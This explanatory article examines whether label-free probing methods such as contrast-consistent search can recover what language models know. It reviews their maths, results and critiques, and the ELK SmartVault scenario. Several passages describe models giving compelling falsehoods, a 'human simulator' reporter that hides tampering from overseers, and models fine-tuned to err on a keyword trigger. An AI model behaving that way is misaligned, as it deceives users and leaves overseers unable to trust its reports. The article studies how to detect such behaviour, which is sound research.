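# Can unsupervised discovery of what language models know scale to larger models?

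## What it means to find a language model's knowledge without labels

Unsupervised knowledge discovery is a line of AI research that tries to determine, from a language model's internal workings, whether the model treats a given statement as true. "Unsupervised" means that researchers give the method no correct answers to learn from. Interest in it comes mainly from people who expect models to eventually know things that humans do not, and who want to access that knowledge when no human can supply the right answer.

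A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. They feed it a passage, have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust the weights to give more probability to the token that came next. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text, including text that opens with a question. Most developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to favor answers that score well. These two stages reward the model for matching what people wrote and what raters like, rather than for truth itself.

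### Activations, probes and labels

The network turns input text into output probabilities through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for each token and computes a new list. These intermediate lists are the model's activations, and each may have thousands of entries. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, and a researcher with access to the model can copy the activations at any of them.

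A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input and gives a property of the text as output, leaving the model itself unchanged. The commonest kind is linear. Write φ(x) for the activations that a statement x produces. The probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

where θ is a list of numbers as long as φ(x), b is a single number, and σ is a function that squeezes any value into the range between 0 and 1, so that p(x) can serve as the probability that x is true. Geometrically, θ picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it each statement lies. If true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, θ is a truth direction.

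A supervised probe learns θ and b from labels, which are correct answers that people supply. The researcher marks each statement as true or false, then adjusts θ and b until p(x) is near 1 for the statements marked true and near 0 for the rest. Logistic regression is the standard way to do this. An unsupervised probe uses the same activations without labels. The researcher instead specifies a property that the correct answers must have, whatever they are, and searches for θ and b that give outputs with that property.

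*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction along which the two answers get confident and opposite values. CCS also does not rely on the model's outputs. Zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model outright and taking its answer, needs no labels either, but it only works if the output is correct, and the researchers had reason to doubt that.

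Information in a model's activations is no easier to find without labels. Burns and colleagues assume that a small supervised probe would succeed on the same activations if labels were available, and they treat that probe's accuracy as a ceiling for their own method. They still need labels to measure how often their probe is right, so an accuracy figure for a label-free method covers only questions that somebody could answer.

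### Why a model's output can differ from what it knows

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge" to mean real-world information encoded in a model's weights, without taking a view about minds. Latent knowledge is information that the model has and uses internally, whether or not that information appears in its output. In the talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gave the example of a network that predicts the next frame of a video. The network isn't asked for the positions and velocities of the objects on screen, but inferring them will improve its predictions, so training may well produce a network that infers them.

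Experiments have shown that goldfish can remember things for longer than a few seconds, but popular writing often repeats the opposite. Even if a model's training text included both claims and its weights encode the correct answer, the myth may still be the likelier continuation when the question comes up in a casual conversation. In that case, a model that predicts text well will produce the myth. Fine-tuning may not help, because raters who believe the myth will mark down the correct answer, and the training will push the model towards the myth. Burns and colleagues add the case of a chatbot that is trained to hold users' attention and learns to generate compelling falsehoods. In each case the problem is what the training rewards, not what the model is able to do, so Burns and colleagues doubt that making models bigger will fix it.

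Researchers have also produced the gap deliberately. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting a model that imitates its context to keep answering wrongly. With UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of their label-free probe went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, most of the models they tried were robust to the wrong answers, so this is a result about one model.

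*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* separates what a model knows from what it outputs more cleanly. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit group, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually gave the correct answer even for those prompts. This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct answer when its output is wrong. It is weaker evidence that the answer can be found without labels, because the best probe, logistic regression, was trained on labels. A model trained to make errors on a keyword may also be an easier case than a model whose errors arose through ordinary training.

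### Questions that nobody can label

A supervised probe would work for the goldfish example, since a biologist can supply the label. Supervision becomes a problem with superhuman questions, whose answers the model knows but no human can supply or check. Farquhar and colleagues argue more broadly that people have no ground truth for what a model knows, only for what they think they know themselves.

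Training on the questions people can answer may not carry over to the ones they cannot. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explained how it could fail. The report imagines a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. A network called the predictor takes in the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a human to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still appears to show it. To predict that video, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering, so the network contains information that the video leaves out.

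Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on easy scenes, in which a weak AI works the devices and any tampering is obvious to the people who write the labels. Two quite different reporters could come out of this:

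- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might keep a record of what occupies each point in space, for instance. The translator would look up which points hold the diamond, find that they are inside the thief's bag, and report that.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and the list of actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion.

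On the easy scenes a careful person reaches the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. They differ only when a person would be fooled, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Nothing in the training scheme rules out the simulator. That is enough for Christiano and colleagues, who look for any plausible case in which a proposal fails and do not claim that training would produce the simulator. If the labels contain errors, however, training would favour the simulator, because one that reproduces the labellers' mistakes matches the labels better than a translator that corrects them.

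A probe on a language model faces the same problem as the reporter. If its training labels come from people who believe the myth about goldfish, the best-scoring probe is one that tracks popular opinion. Training without labels helps by removing that pressure. But the activations still contain popular opinion, because estimating what a human would write is useful for predicting human writing, so a label-free probe could still find it.

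Research mathematics shows most clearly how far models already answer questions that few people can check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 preprints generated by an internal model. The company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems in the release and found that 42% had a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. On 10 November five physicists accepted another OpenAI proof, that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. They checked that the proof's Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully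 understand" the 1,147-page written argument, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported. Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians passed it through several proof-checkers within a day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge conceded in a footnote to his announcement that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*.

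These questions are not strictly superhuman, because a program such as Lean can check an answer that no person can follow. Hindustan Times contrasted this with medicine and materials science, which have nothing comparable. Understanding AI also cautioned that it is uncertain how much of this ability extends beyond mathematics and programming. But if a model came to know whether an untested compound was toxic, there would be no label to train on and no proof-checker to run. We would have only the model's activations and its output, which we would have reasons to doubt.

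In December 2022 Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, argued that there is no obvious reason for a method that never uses human answers to fail on questions humans can't answer, so its success on ordinary questions is some evidence that it would work on those too. He expected much larger models to represent simply whether answers to those harder questions are true, and he expected further tests without labels to distinguish truth from the few other features that resemble it.

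That claim rests on three premises. First, a much larger model must work out whether a statement is true when processing it, which predicting text may not always require. Second, the model must store the result simply enough for a small probe, such as a linear one, to read it. Third, it must be possible to distinguish truth from other features that follow the same rules of consistency. Someone who is sure that a goldfish forgets within seconds will also deny that it remembers for longer, so a record of popular opinion passes the yes-or-no test as easily as a record of the facts. Farquhar and colleagues criticize this last premise. They conclude from their experiments that existing label-free methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it is related to knowledge.

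## How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, uses a set of yes-or-no questions without answers to train a linear probe that can predict the answers to new ones.

### From question to prediction

The researcher first turns each question into a contrast pair by writing it once with each answer. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. Other answers also work if they are mutually exclusive, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

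The model then processes each half of the pair separately, and the researcher records its activations. The main experiments use the activations at the last token in the last layer. The half that ends in "Yes" is x⁺, the half that ends in "No" is x⁻, and their activations are two lists of numbers, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

These lists differ because one statement is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that picked up the closing word would give opposite values for every pair and would be useless. To prevent this, the researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" halves to get μ⁺, averages those of the "No" halves to get μ⁻, and subtracts each average from its own group:

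φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Whatever the word "Yes" adds to every statement in its group is part of μ⁺, so the subtraction removes it.

This step can also remove the difference between true and false if most questions have the same answer. Suppose that along some direction a true statement lies at +1 and a false one at −1. If half of the questions have the answer "Yes", both groups average 0 along that direction, and the two halves of each pair stay 2 apart. If nine in ten have the answer "Yes", the "Yes" group averages 0.8 and the "No" group −0.8. After the subtraction, the halves of a question whose answer is "Yes" lie at 0.2 and −0.2, only 0.4 apart, and a little noise can put them in the wrong order. If every answer is "Yes", the gap is zero. Burns and colleagues avoided this by using their labels to balance the datasets. Someone without labels who is looking for a few toxic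 compounds among thousands of harmless ones could not do the same.

A linear probe of the kind described earlier maps the normalized activations to two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" statement is true and p⁻ that the "No" statement is true. Training adjusts the probe's θ and b to reduce a loss, which is a number that is high when the outputs lack the property the researcher wants. The loss in CCS has two parts:

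consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. CCS adds the two losses and averages the total over all contrast pairs. The search starts from a random direction and makes 1,000 passes through the data, changing θ and b in small steps to reduce this average. Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times from different starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels.

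For a new question, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". The prediction is their average, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)], and an average above 0.5 counts as "Yes". For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8 and the prediction is 0.85. The table gives the losses for these and other values of p⁺ and p⁻.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Prediction |
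|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both parts of the loss are necessary. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly consistent but uninformative, and only the confidence loss, at 0.25, penalizes it. A probe that outputs 0 for everything has no confidence loss, but its consistency loss is 1. The lowest total loss for a probe with a constant output is 0.20, when that output is 0.4. A probe that separates the two halves of most pairs can get well below that, even if the separation has nothing to do with truth.

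### Which side means "true"

Swapping p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 leaves the total loss at 0.05 but changes the prediction from 0.85 to 0.15. A probe that gives high values to false statements can therefore reach as low a loss as one that gives high values to true statements. CCS sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true.

Burns and colleagues used labels to settle this. They scored each probe on the test questions under both readings and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that was right 30% of the time counted as right 70% of the time. This uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it means no reported accuracy can be below 50%.

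This scoring also makes 50% the wrong baseline. A replication, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), scored untrained probes with random weights the same way, and they averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better reading explains little of that, since coin flips scored this way would average about 52% on 400 test questions, the number in most of the original datasets. On those easier datasets, even a random direction must therefore contain much information about the right answer. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the error rate by a factor of five, and he doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

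Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to tell which group contains the true statements without using labels, though they did not try it. If a working probe puts two statements in different groups, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Grass is purple", one is true and the other is false, so "Cats are mammals and grass is purple" must be false. The group the probe assigns to this combined sentence is therefore the false group. Replacing "and" with "or" gives a sentence that must be true, which provides a second check.

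In 2023, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions in this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. This only works if a probe trained on simple sentences also works on compound ones. About 500 evaluations in *CCS on compound sentences* suggest that probes are unlikely to transfer between the two in Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, but that they transfer somewhat better in its successor, Llama 3 70B. However, good transfer may not be needed. A researcher has only one bit to determine and can take a majority vote over hundreds of compound sentences, so the probe would only need to classify them slightly better than chance. If it did no better than chance, the vote would be useless or would pick the wrong group.

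### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The questions covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles and encyclopedia entries, whether one text implies another, the more likely ending of a story, physical common sense and general yes-or-no questions. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 in one case), 60% for training and 40% for testing. To make the results depend less on wording, they phrased each task in about nine ways and averaged over them.

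Burns and colleagues compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, both raw and calibrated. Calibration corrects a model's leaning towards one answer by moving the threshold until half of its answers are "Yes", and it raised accuracy by about 4 points. Logistic regression, trained on the same activations with labels, served as the ceiling. The table gives the average accuracies in percent, including results for principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique they tried as an alternative to CCS.

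| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on contrast pairs | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

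The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS beat calibrated prompting by an average of 4 points. Burns and colleagues put the standard error from their choice of questions at no more than 0.8 points, so that choice is unlikely to explain the gain. But the average covers only five models, and T5 accounts for more than half of the gain. Without T5, the average gain would be just under 2 points. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much between phrasings as that of calibrated prompting.

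CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the supervised probe, or 40% of the gap between raw prompting and the probe. The remaining 12 points may not all be knowledge that CCS missed, because a supervised probe can learn from labels what the task is as well as where the model stores the answer.

These experiments do not show how accuracy changes with model size, because the six models differ in design and training, and Burns and colleagues did not run CCS on small and large versions of the same one. The closest to a controlled comparison is between T5 and UnifiedQA, which is T5 further trained to answer questions. CCS was almost 11 points more accurate on UnifiedQA. GPT-J, the only one of the six trained purely to predict the next token, had the lowest CCS accuracy, at 61.7%.

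The choice of layer may partly explain GPT-J's low score. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, and that accuracy fell less eight layers earlier. The last layer of such a model mainly predicts the next word, so it may no longer hold much information about whether the preceding sentence is true.

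In the test with misleading prompts, CCS held steady on UnifiedQA while the model's own answers got worse, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears. Burns and colleagues put absurd wrong answers before each question, including ones about a telescope that works by eye beams and the square root of a banana. Correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the context was unusual, not because it was imitating falsehoods. The result also depended on which part of the model the activations came from. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. CCS was robust on the encoder, but on the decoder its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop similar to that in the model's own answers.

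An experiment with DeBERTa is better evidence that CCS finds more than the model's output. Burns and colleagues gave a version trained only to fill in blanked-out words product reviews with no blanks, and placed the candidate answer in the middle of the text. The output at the final token then has no obvious connection to the answer. Zero-shot prompting adapted to this setting reached 71.6% accuracy, and CCS reached 93.7%.

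CCS learns more than the quirks of one dataset. Probes that Burns and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same task. The activations must therefore contain some feature common to sentiment, topics and story endings. That feature could be truth or something looser, such as whether an answer fits the text before it.

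### Why a much simpler method does almost as well

The loss, which is the part of CCS that uses the logic of truth, may contribute little to these results. PCA, which uses no such logic, averaged 70.1%, about 98% of CCS's accuracy.

PCA finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, called the top principal component. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair, φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), and split the questions into two groups by whether the difference was positive or negative along that direction. A related method, which looks for a direction that separates the differences into two tight clusters, averaged 70.2% accuracy.

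Subtracting one half of a contrast pair from the other removes everything the two halves share, and truth is one of the few things they do not share. Suppose that along the truth direction, one question has its "Yes" half at 2 and its "No" half at −2, while a second question has them the other way round. The differences are 4 and −4, which are far apart. Now take a direction that represents the topic of the question, with both halves of the first question at 2 and both halves of the second at −2. The topic may be as prominent in the activations as truth, but both differences are 0, so PCA cannot pick the topic direction.

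PCA also turns out to contain something like the two CCS losses. If Y stands for the positions of the "Yes" halves along a direction and N for those of the "No" halves, then

Var(Y − N) = Var(Y) + Var(N) − 2 Cov(Y, N)

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be high where the other is low. The two variances are large when statements lie far from the middle, much as the confidence loss requires. The covariance term is large when the halves of a pair lie on opposite sides, as consistency requires. In the example, truth scores 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 and topic scores 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

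The behaviour of CCS on new questions is further evidence that the loss does not explain its accuracy. The 2023 replication, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that the loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.20, which is what a probe would get by always answering 0.4. The probes often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, with high confidence, but they were still accurate because the correct half usually got the higher value. Burns replied that the distinction between training and test questions matters less for a method without labels, since researchers can train it on the questions they want answered.

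The same replication found that the direction is far from unique. It ran CCS for twenty rounds, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On most datasets accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds; on UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Burns agreed that CCS does not find a uniquely good direction, but wanted to know whether the twenty probes sort statements in roughly the same way, in which case he would regard them as equivalent.

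### What each loss contributes

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined what each half of the loss does. They worked with layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and trained each probe from 30 random starting points. They used a symmetric version of the confidence loss, which is also low when either probability is close to 1.

On five datasets where CCS works reliably, its average accuracy ranged from 87% to 100%. Accuracy was still between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, but fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. The consistency loss, which expresses the logic of "Yes" and "No", thus contributes much less than the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced to rule out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to both answers.

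Schouten and Bloem tested whether the consistency loss did badly only because nothing stopped it from reaching that empty solution. They blocked the solution in other ways, by fixing the length of θ at 1 so that it could not shrink to zero, and by removing every direction along which the training data did not vary. Accuracy with the consistency loss stayed between 58% and 77%, so the confidence loss must do more than block the empty solution.

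They argue that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. A probability is close to 0 or 1 only if the statement lies far out along the probe's direction. When the length of θ is fixed, moving many statements far out requires a direction along which the activations are widely spread. On the IMDB film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the top principal component. This is a strong resemblance, since cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Probes trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no similarity to the top components.

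Consistency alone is a weak criterion because a direction along which the activations hardly vary also satisfies it. Every statement then gets a probability near 0.5, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to about 1. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the useful property is relative consistency, meaning that the two halves of each pair should nearly cancel out, relative to how much the activations vary along that direction.

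### CCS as an eigenproblem

Relative consistency has a formula that needs no gradual search. Arrange the normalized activations of the "Yes" halves as the rows of a table of numbers, X₊, and those of the "No" halves as the rows of another, X₋. The sum C = X₊ + X₋ contains what the halves of each pair have in common. For a direction n, Schouten and Bloem take the spread of C along n and subtract the spread of all the individual activations. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

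2 × Σ (n · φ̃(x⁺)) (n · φ̃(x⁻))

with the sum running over all contrast pairs. Each term multiplies the positions of the two halves. The product is strongly negative if they lie far out on opposite sides, positive if they lie on the same side, and close to zero if the direction is flat. In the example with two questions, truth scores −16 and topic scores +16.

The direction that makes this sum most negative is an eigenvector of the matrix X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊, meaning a direction that the matrix only scales. Standard software computes all the eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs oppose each other along it. The method has no random starting point, so it gives the same answer every time. Unlike PCA on the differences, it keeps only the covariance and drops the two variances, which can favour a direction just because the activations are spread out along it. *Comparing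 Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that a different loss, also built from the sums and differences of the pairs, can produce a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS.

Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on nine datasets, taking activations at the answer or at the full stop after it. The table gives accuracies in percent. For CCS, it gives the median over the 30 starting points, with the range in brackets.

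| Dataset | CCS, answer | PCA, answer | Eigenproblem, answer | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | Eigenproblem, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 (100–100) | 100 | 100 | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 (99–99) | 98 | 98 | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 (94–94) | 94 | 94 | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 |
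| IMDB reviews | 87 (86–88) | 87 | 87 | 88 (87–89) | 87 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 (84–87) | 82 | 84 | 93 (48–94) | 86 | 89 |
| SNLI | 86 (49–90) | 77 | 82 | 85 (81–93) | 81 | 87 |
| COPA | 55 (51–68) | 54 | 53 | 47 (47–52) | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 50 (46–61) | 49 | 50 | 57 (45–68) | 58 | 58 |

Solving the eigenproblem gives results within a point or so of CCS's where CCS is reliable. When CCS's results vary with its starting point, the eigenproblem's result usually falls within their range.

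The claim that PCA is nearly as good as CCS doesn't always hold at the full stop, one token after the answer. There, PCA's top component does little better than guessing on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, while CCS gets above 90%. The information is in lower components. The second gets 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth gets 94% on comparisons. Truth tends to be the most prominent difference between the halves of a pair at the answer token, but another difference can be more prominent one token later. CCS then has a clear advantage because it accounts for consistency.

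On COPA and RTE, every method is close to chance. Each COPA question is about the more likely cause or effect of an event. For example, when the event is a host serving dinner to his guests, the options include that the guests went hungry and that they were gracious. Schouten and Bloem found that two eigenvalues stood out on this dataset instead of one. They read the examples furthest out along the direction with the largest eigenvalue and found unpleasant outcomes at one end and pleasant ones at the other. The options in COPA often differ in sentiment as well as in truth, and for this model sentiment was the stronger contrast. The direction with the second-largest eigenvalue predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes. Schouten and Bloem needed COPA's labels to measure that accuracy, and such labels would not exist for superhuman questions.

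## The argument that methods without labels will carry over to larger models

Burns set out his case for label-free methods in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a December 2022 post that accompanied the CCS paper. He imagines "GPT-n", a much larger successor to OpenAI's GPT-3 that is trained to predict news articles from their dates of publication. If it became very good at predicting articles that nobody had written yet, it would in an important sense know more about the world than people do, but Burns knew of no way, even in principle, to recover that knowledge.

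His argument that a label-free method could do it has five premises:

1. People can train a model to output true claims only if they can judge which claims are true, so training on human feedback will fail on superhuman questions.
2. A method that uses no human answers handles superhuman questions in the same way as ordinary ones, so its success on ordinary questions is some evidence that it will work on superhuman ones.
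3. Neural networks learn features that are useful for their task, and whether a text is true is useful for predicting how it continues.
4. Networks often store useful features in a simple form, such as a direction in the space of activations.
5. Truth obeys logical rules that few other features obey, so a search for features that obey them has a good chance of finding it.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why Burns wanted a method without labels, and premises 3 to 5 why he thought one could work.

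Burns expects one of two problems if raters can't tell whether a complicated claim is true. The model may output only claims that raters can assess, which would make it less useful than a competitor without that limit. Or it may output false claims that the raters fail to catch. Using a model without fine-tuning avoids the need for raters, but the model still tends to repeat human errors.

Burns also avoided labels because he worried that experiments on present models would reveal little about later ones if the experiments depended on people being able to check the answers. He considered people's ability to check answers the most important difference between GPT-3 and GPT-n, so he looked for a method that does not use people's answers. Unlike Christiano, Cotra and Xu, he did not ask for a guarantee against every plausible failure and was willing to rely on structure that networks happen to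 have. In a well-known example of such structure, the numbers a network assigns to "king", minus those for "man", plus those for "woman", are close to those for "queen".

### What Burns claimed and what worried him

Burns claimed fairly little for the 2022 results. They showed that a method could sort answers into true and false with surprising accuracy using only a model's activations, and that this sometimes worked when the model's output was unreliable. In his view, they did not show that future models will represent truth in a simple way when people don't know the answer, or that present models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense. He also thought they did not show that anyone could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, recover superhuman knowledge, or catch a model that was actively deceiving people, as a model might when playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation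 and betrayal.

Burns had three worries about applying CCS to GPT-n, and the method's unreliability troubled him least. CCS sometimes did no better than chance, and it seemed less consistent on autoregressive models, which predict text one token at a time, for reasons he didn't understand. He called it a prototype with plenty of room for easy improvement. This worry deserves more weight than he gave it, because the largest models built since then are autoregressive. A reviewer who returned to the post in early 2024 admired the argument but no longer thought plain CCS particularly promising, partly because its results on such models depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. However, Burns was arguing for a family of methods, and a better one could still work on models where CCS fails.

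His second worry was that GPT-n might know a great deal without computing whether a given sentence is true. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, plays them at a superhuman level, but nothing connects its concepts to language. A language model's most advanced knowledge might similarly have no connection to the sentences people would use to ask about it.

The third worry was that CCS would find the wrong truth-like feature, such as what a human would say instead of what GPT-n believes. Burns thought this was likely to be a problem by default, but that further tests without labels could solve it.

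In the comments under his post, Burns estimated how likely the second worry is to be avoided. He thought there was about a 75–80% chance that a much larger model will represent whether superhuman statements are true, or that developers could easily get it to do so by prompting it or adjusting its training. Most of that probability came from the easy modifications, so his estimate for a model that needs none must be below 40%. He did not estimate the risk of finding the wrong feature, which would lower the approach's overall chance of success.

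Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replied to the post and gave "better than even odds" to the slightly different hypothesis that, for a model that has already learned a lot, reporting the truth is simpler than using its knowledge to give whichever answer scores best in training. He thought this would probably hold for at least some time after models pass human level. He also said it would be "kind of crazy" for every approach Burns had sketched to fail. Burns guessed that Christiano would give his own hypothesis about 60%, so their odds were similar. They disagreed more about how relevant the 2022 experiments were to those odds.

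### From ordinary questions to superhuman ones

CCS takes the same steps whether or not anyone knows the answer to a question, so the method itself may not depend on the level of human ability. But the training data do, because people wrote the text the model learned from, and this ties the model's treatment of sentences to what people say. This was one of Christiano's main reservations. He therefore wanted to see such methods tried on networks that play Go and have never trained on true sentences, where success could not come from a record of what people write. Burns replied that he was already working on this.

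Burns had raised a closely related problem himself. He guessed that the language models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond that, while a superhuman model might also represent what it thinks is actually true. If he was right, CCS worked in 2022 by finding the feature for what a human would say, which it would have to avoid in GPT-n.

High accuracy on ordinary questions may not show whether a probe has found the model's own belief or its estimate of what a human would say. Suppose a probe is equally likely to have found one of three things: the model's belief, its estimate of what a human would say, or something unrelated to truth. Suppose also that either of the first two would produce high accuracy 90% of the time, and an unrelated feature only 10% of the time. If the probe then scores well, the probabilities of the first two each rise from 33%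 to 47%, because an unrelated feature has become unlikely. Further successes on ordinary questions would bring each closer to 50%, but never above it. Other starting probabilities would give different limits, but the ratio between these two probabilities would stay the same as long as both features make success equally likely.

The results therefore support only a conditional claim, which is how Burns worded it. If future models represent their beliefs the way present models represent truth-like features, CCS has a chance of finding those beliefs "without being biased toward" what a human would say. Even without that bias, CCS could still find either of the two features.

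The blog post *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* raised the possibility that CCS might find stranger features that happen to be consistent. Its author raised this with Burns by email, who replied that "it also empirically just seems like the method works". This satisfied the author, but good accuracy only rules out features that give wrong answers to the labelled questions. A feature could still agree with the truth on all of those questions and differ from it later.

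Labels also had some influence on CCS itself. Burns said he saw no sign of success for a while because many details had to be right before any signal appeared. He first got results with a version based on PCA, then with one that looked for clusters, and reached CCS after another round of experiments. To see whether a version worked, he had to compare its output with known answers. He didn't train any probe on those answers, but they influenced which method he kept. A method chosen because it works on ordinary questions may depend on something particular to them.

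Readers of the post suggested experiments that could better separate belief from human opinion. One was to use questions that people often get wrong, such as what happens if you break a mirror. A small model might answer that the glass shatters, while a larger one, being better at imitating people, might answer that you get seven years of bad luck. Running CCS on both would help show whether the larger model had a worse representation of the truth or only a worse output. Another reader suggested using scientific claims that are undecided but likely to be settled soon. Researchers could record the probe's predictions and compare them with the results. This comes closest to a test on superhuman questions, but a model may also encode what experts expect, so the probe would have to predict the results better than the experts do. Burns agreed that a shortage of good tests was holding the work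 back.

### Is it the absence of labels that matters?

Christiano's main objection to Burns was that how simply the model represents truth matters more than whether a method uses labels.

If truth is a single direction in the activations, the direct translator from *Eliciting latent knowledge* only has to read off that direction, so it is much simpler than the human simulator. Developers who train with labels can then use regularization, which adds a penalty for complexity to the loss, to favour the simplest reporter that fits the labels. A supervised probe would therefore find the truth, and so would CCS. If the model instead represents truth in a complicated way, regularization may favour the simulator, and a linear CCS probe has no truth direction to find. In both cases the supervised and unsupervised methods succeed or fail together, because they rely on much the same assumption, that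 the model represents truth simply.

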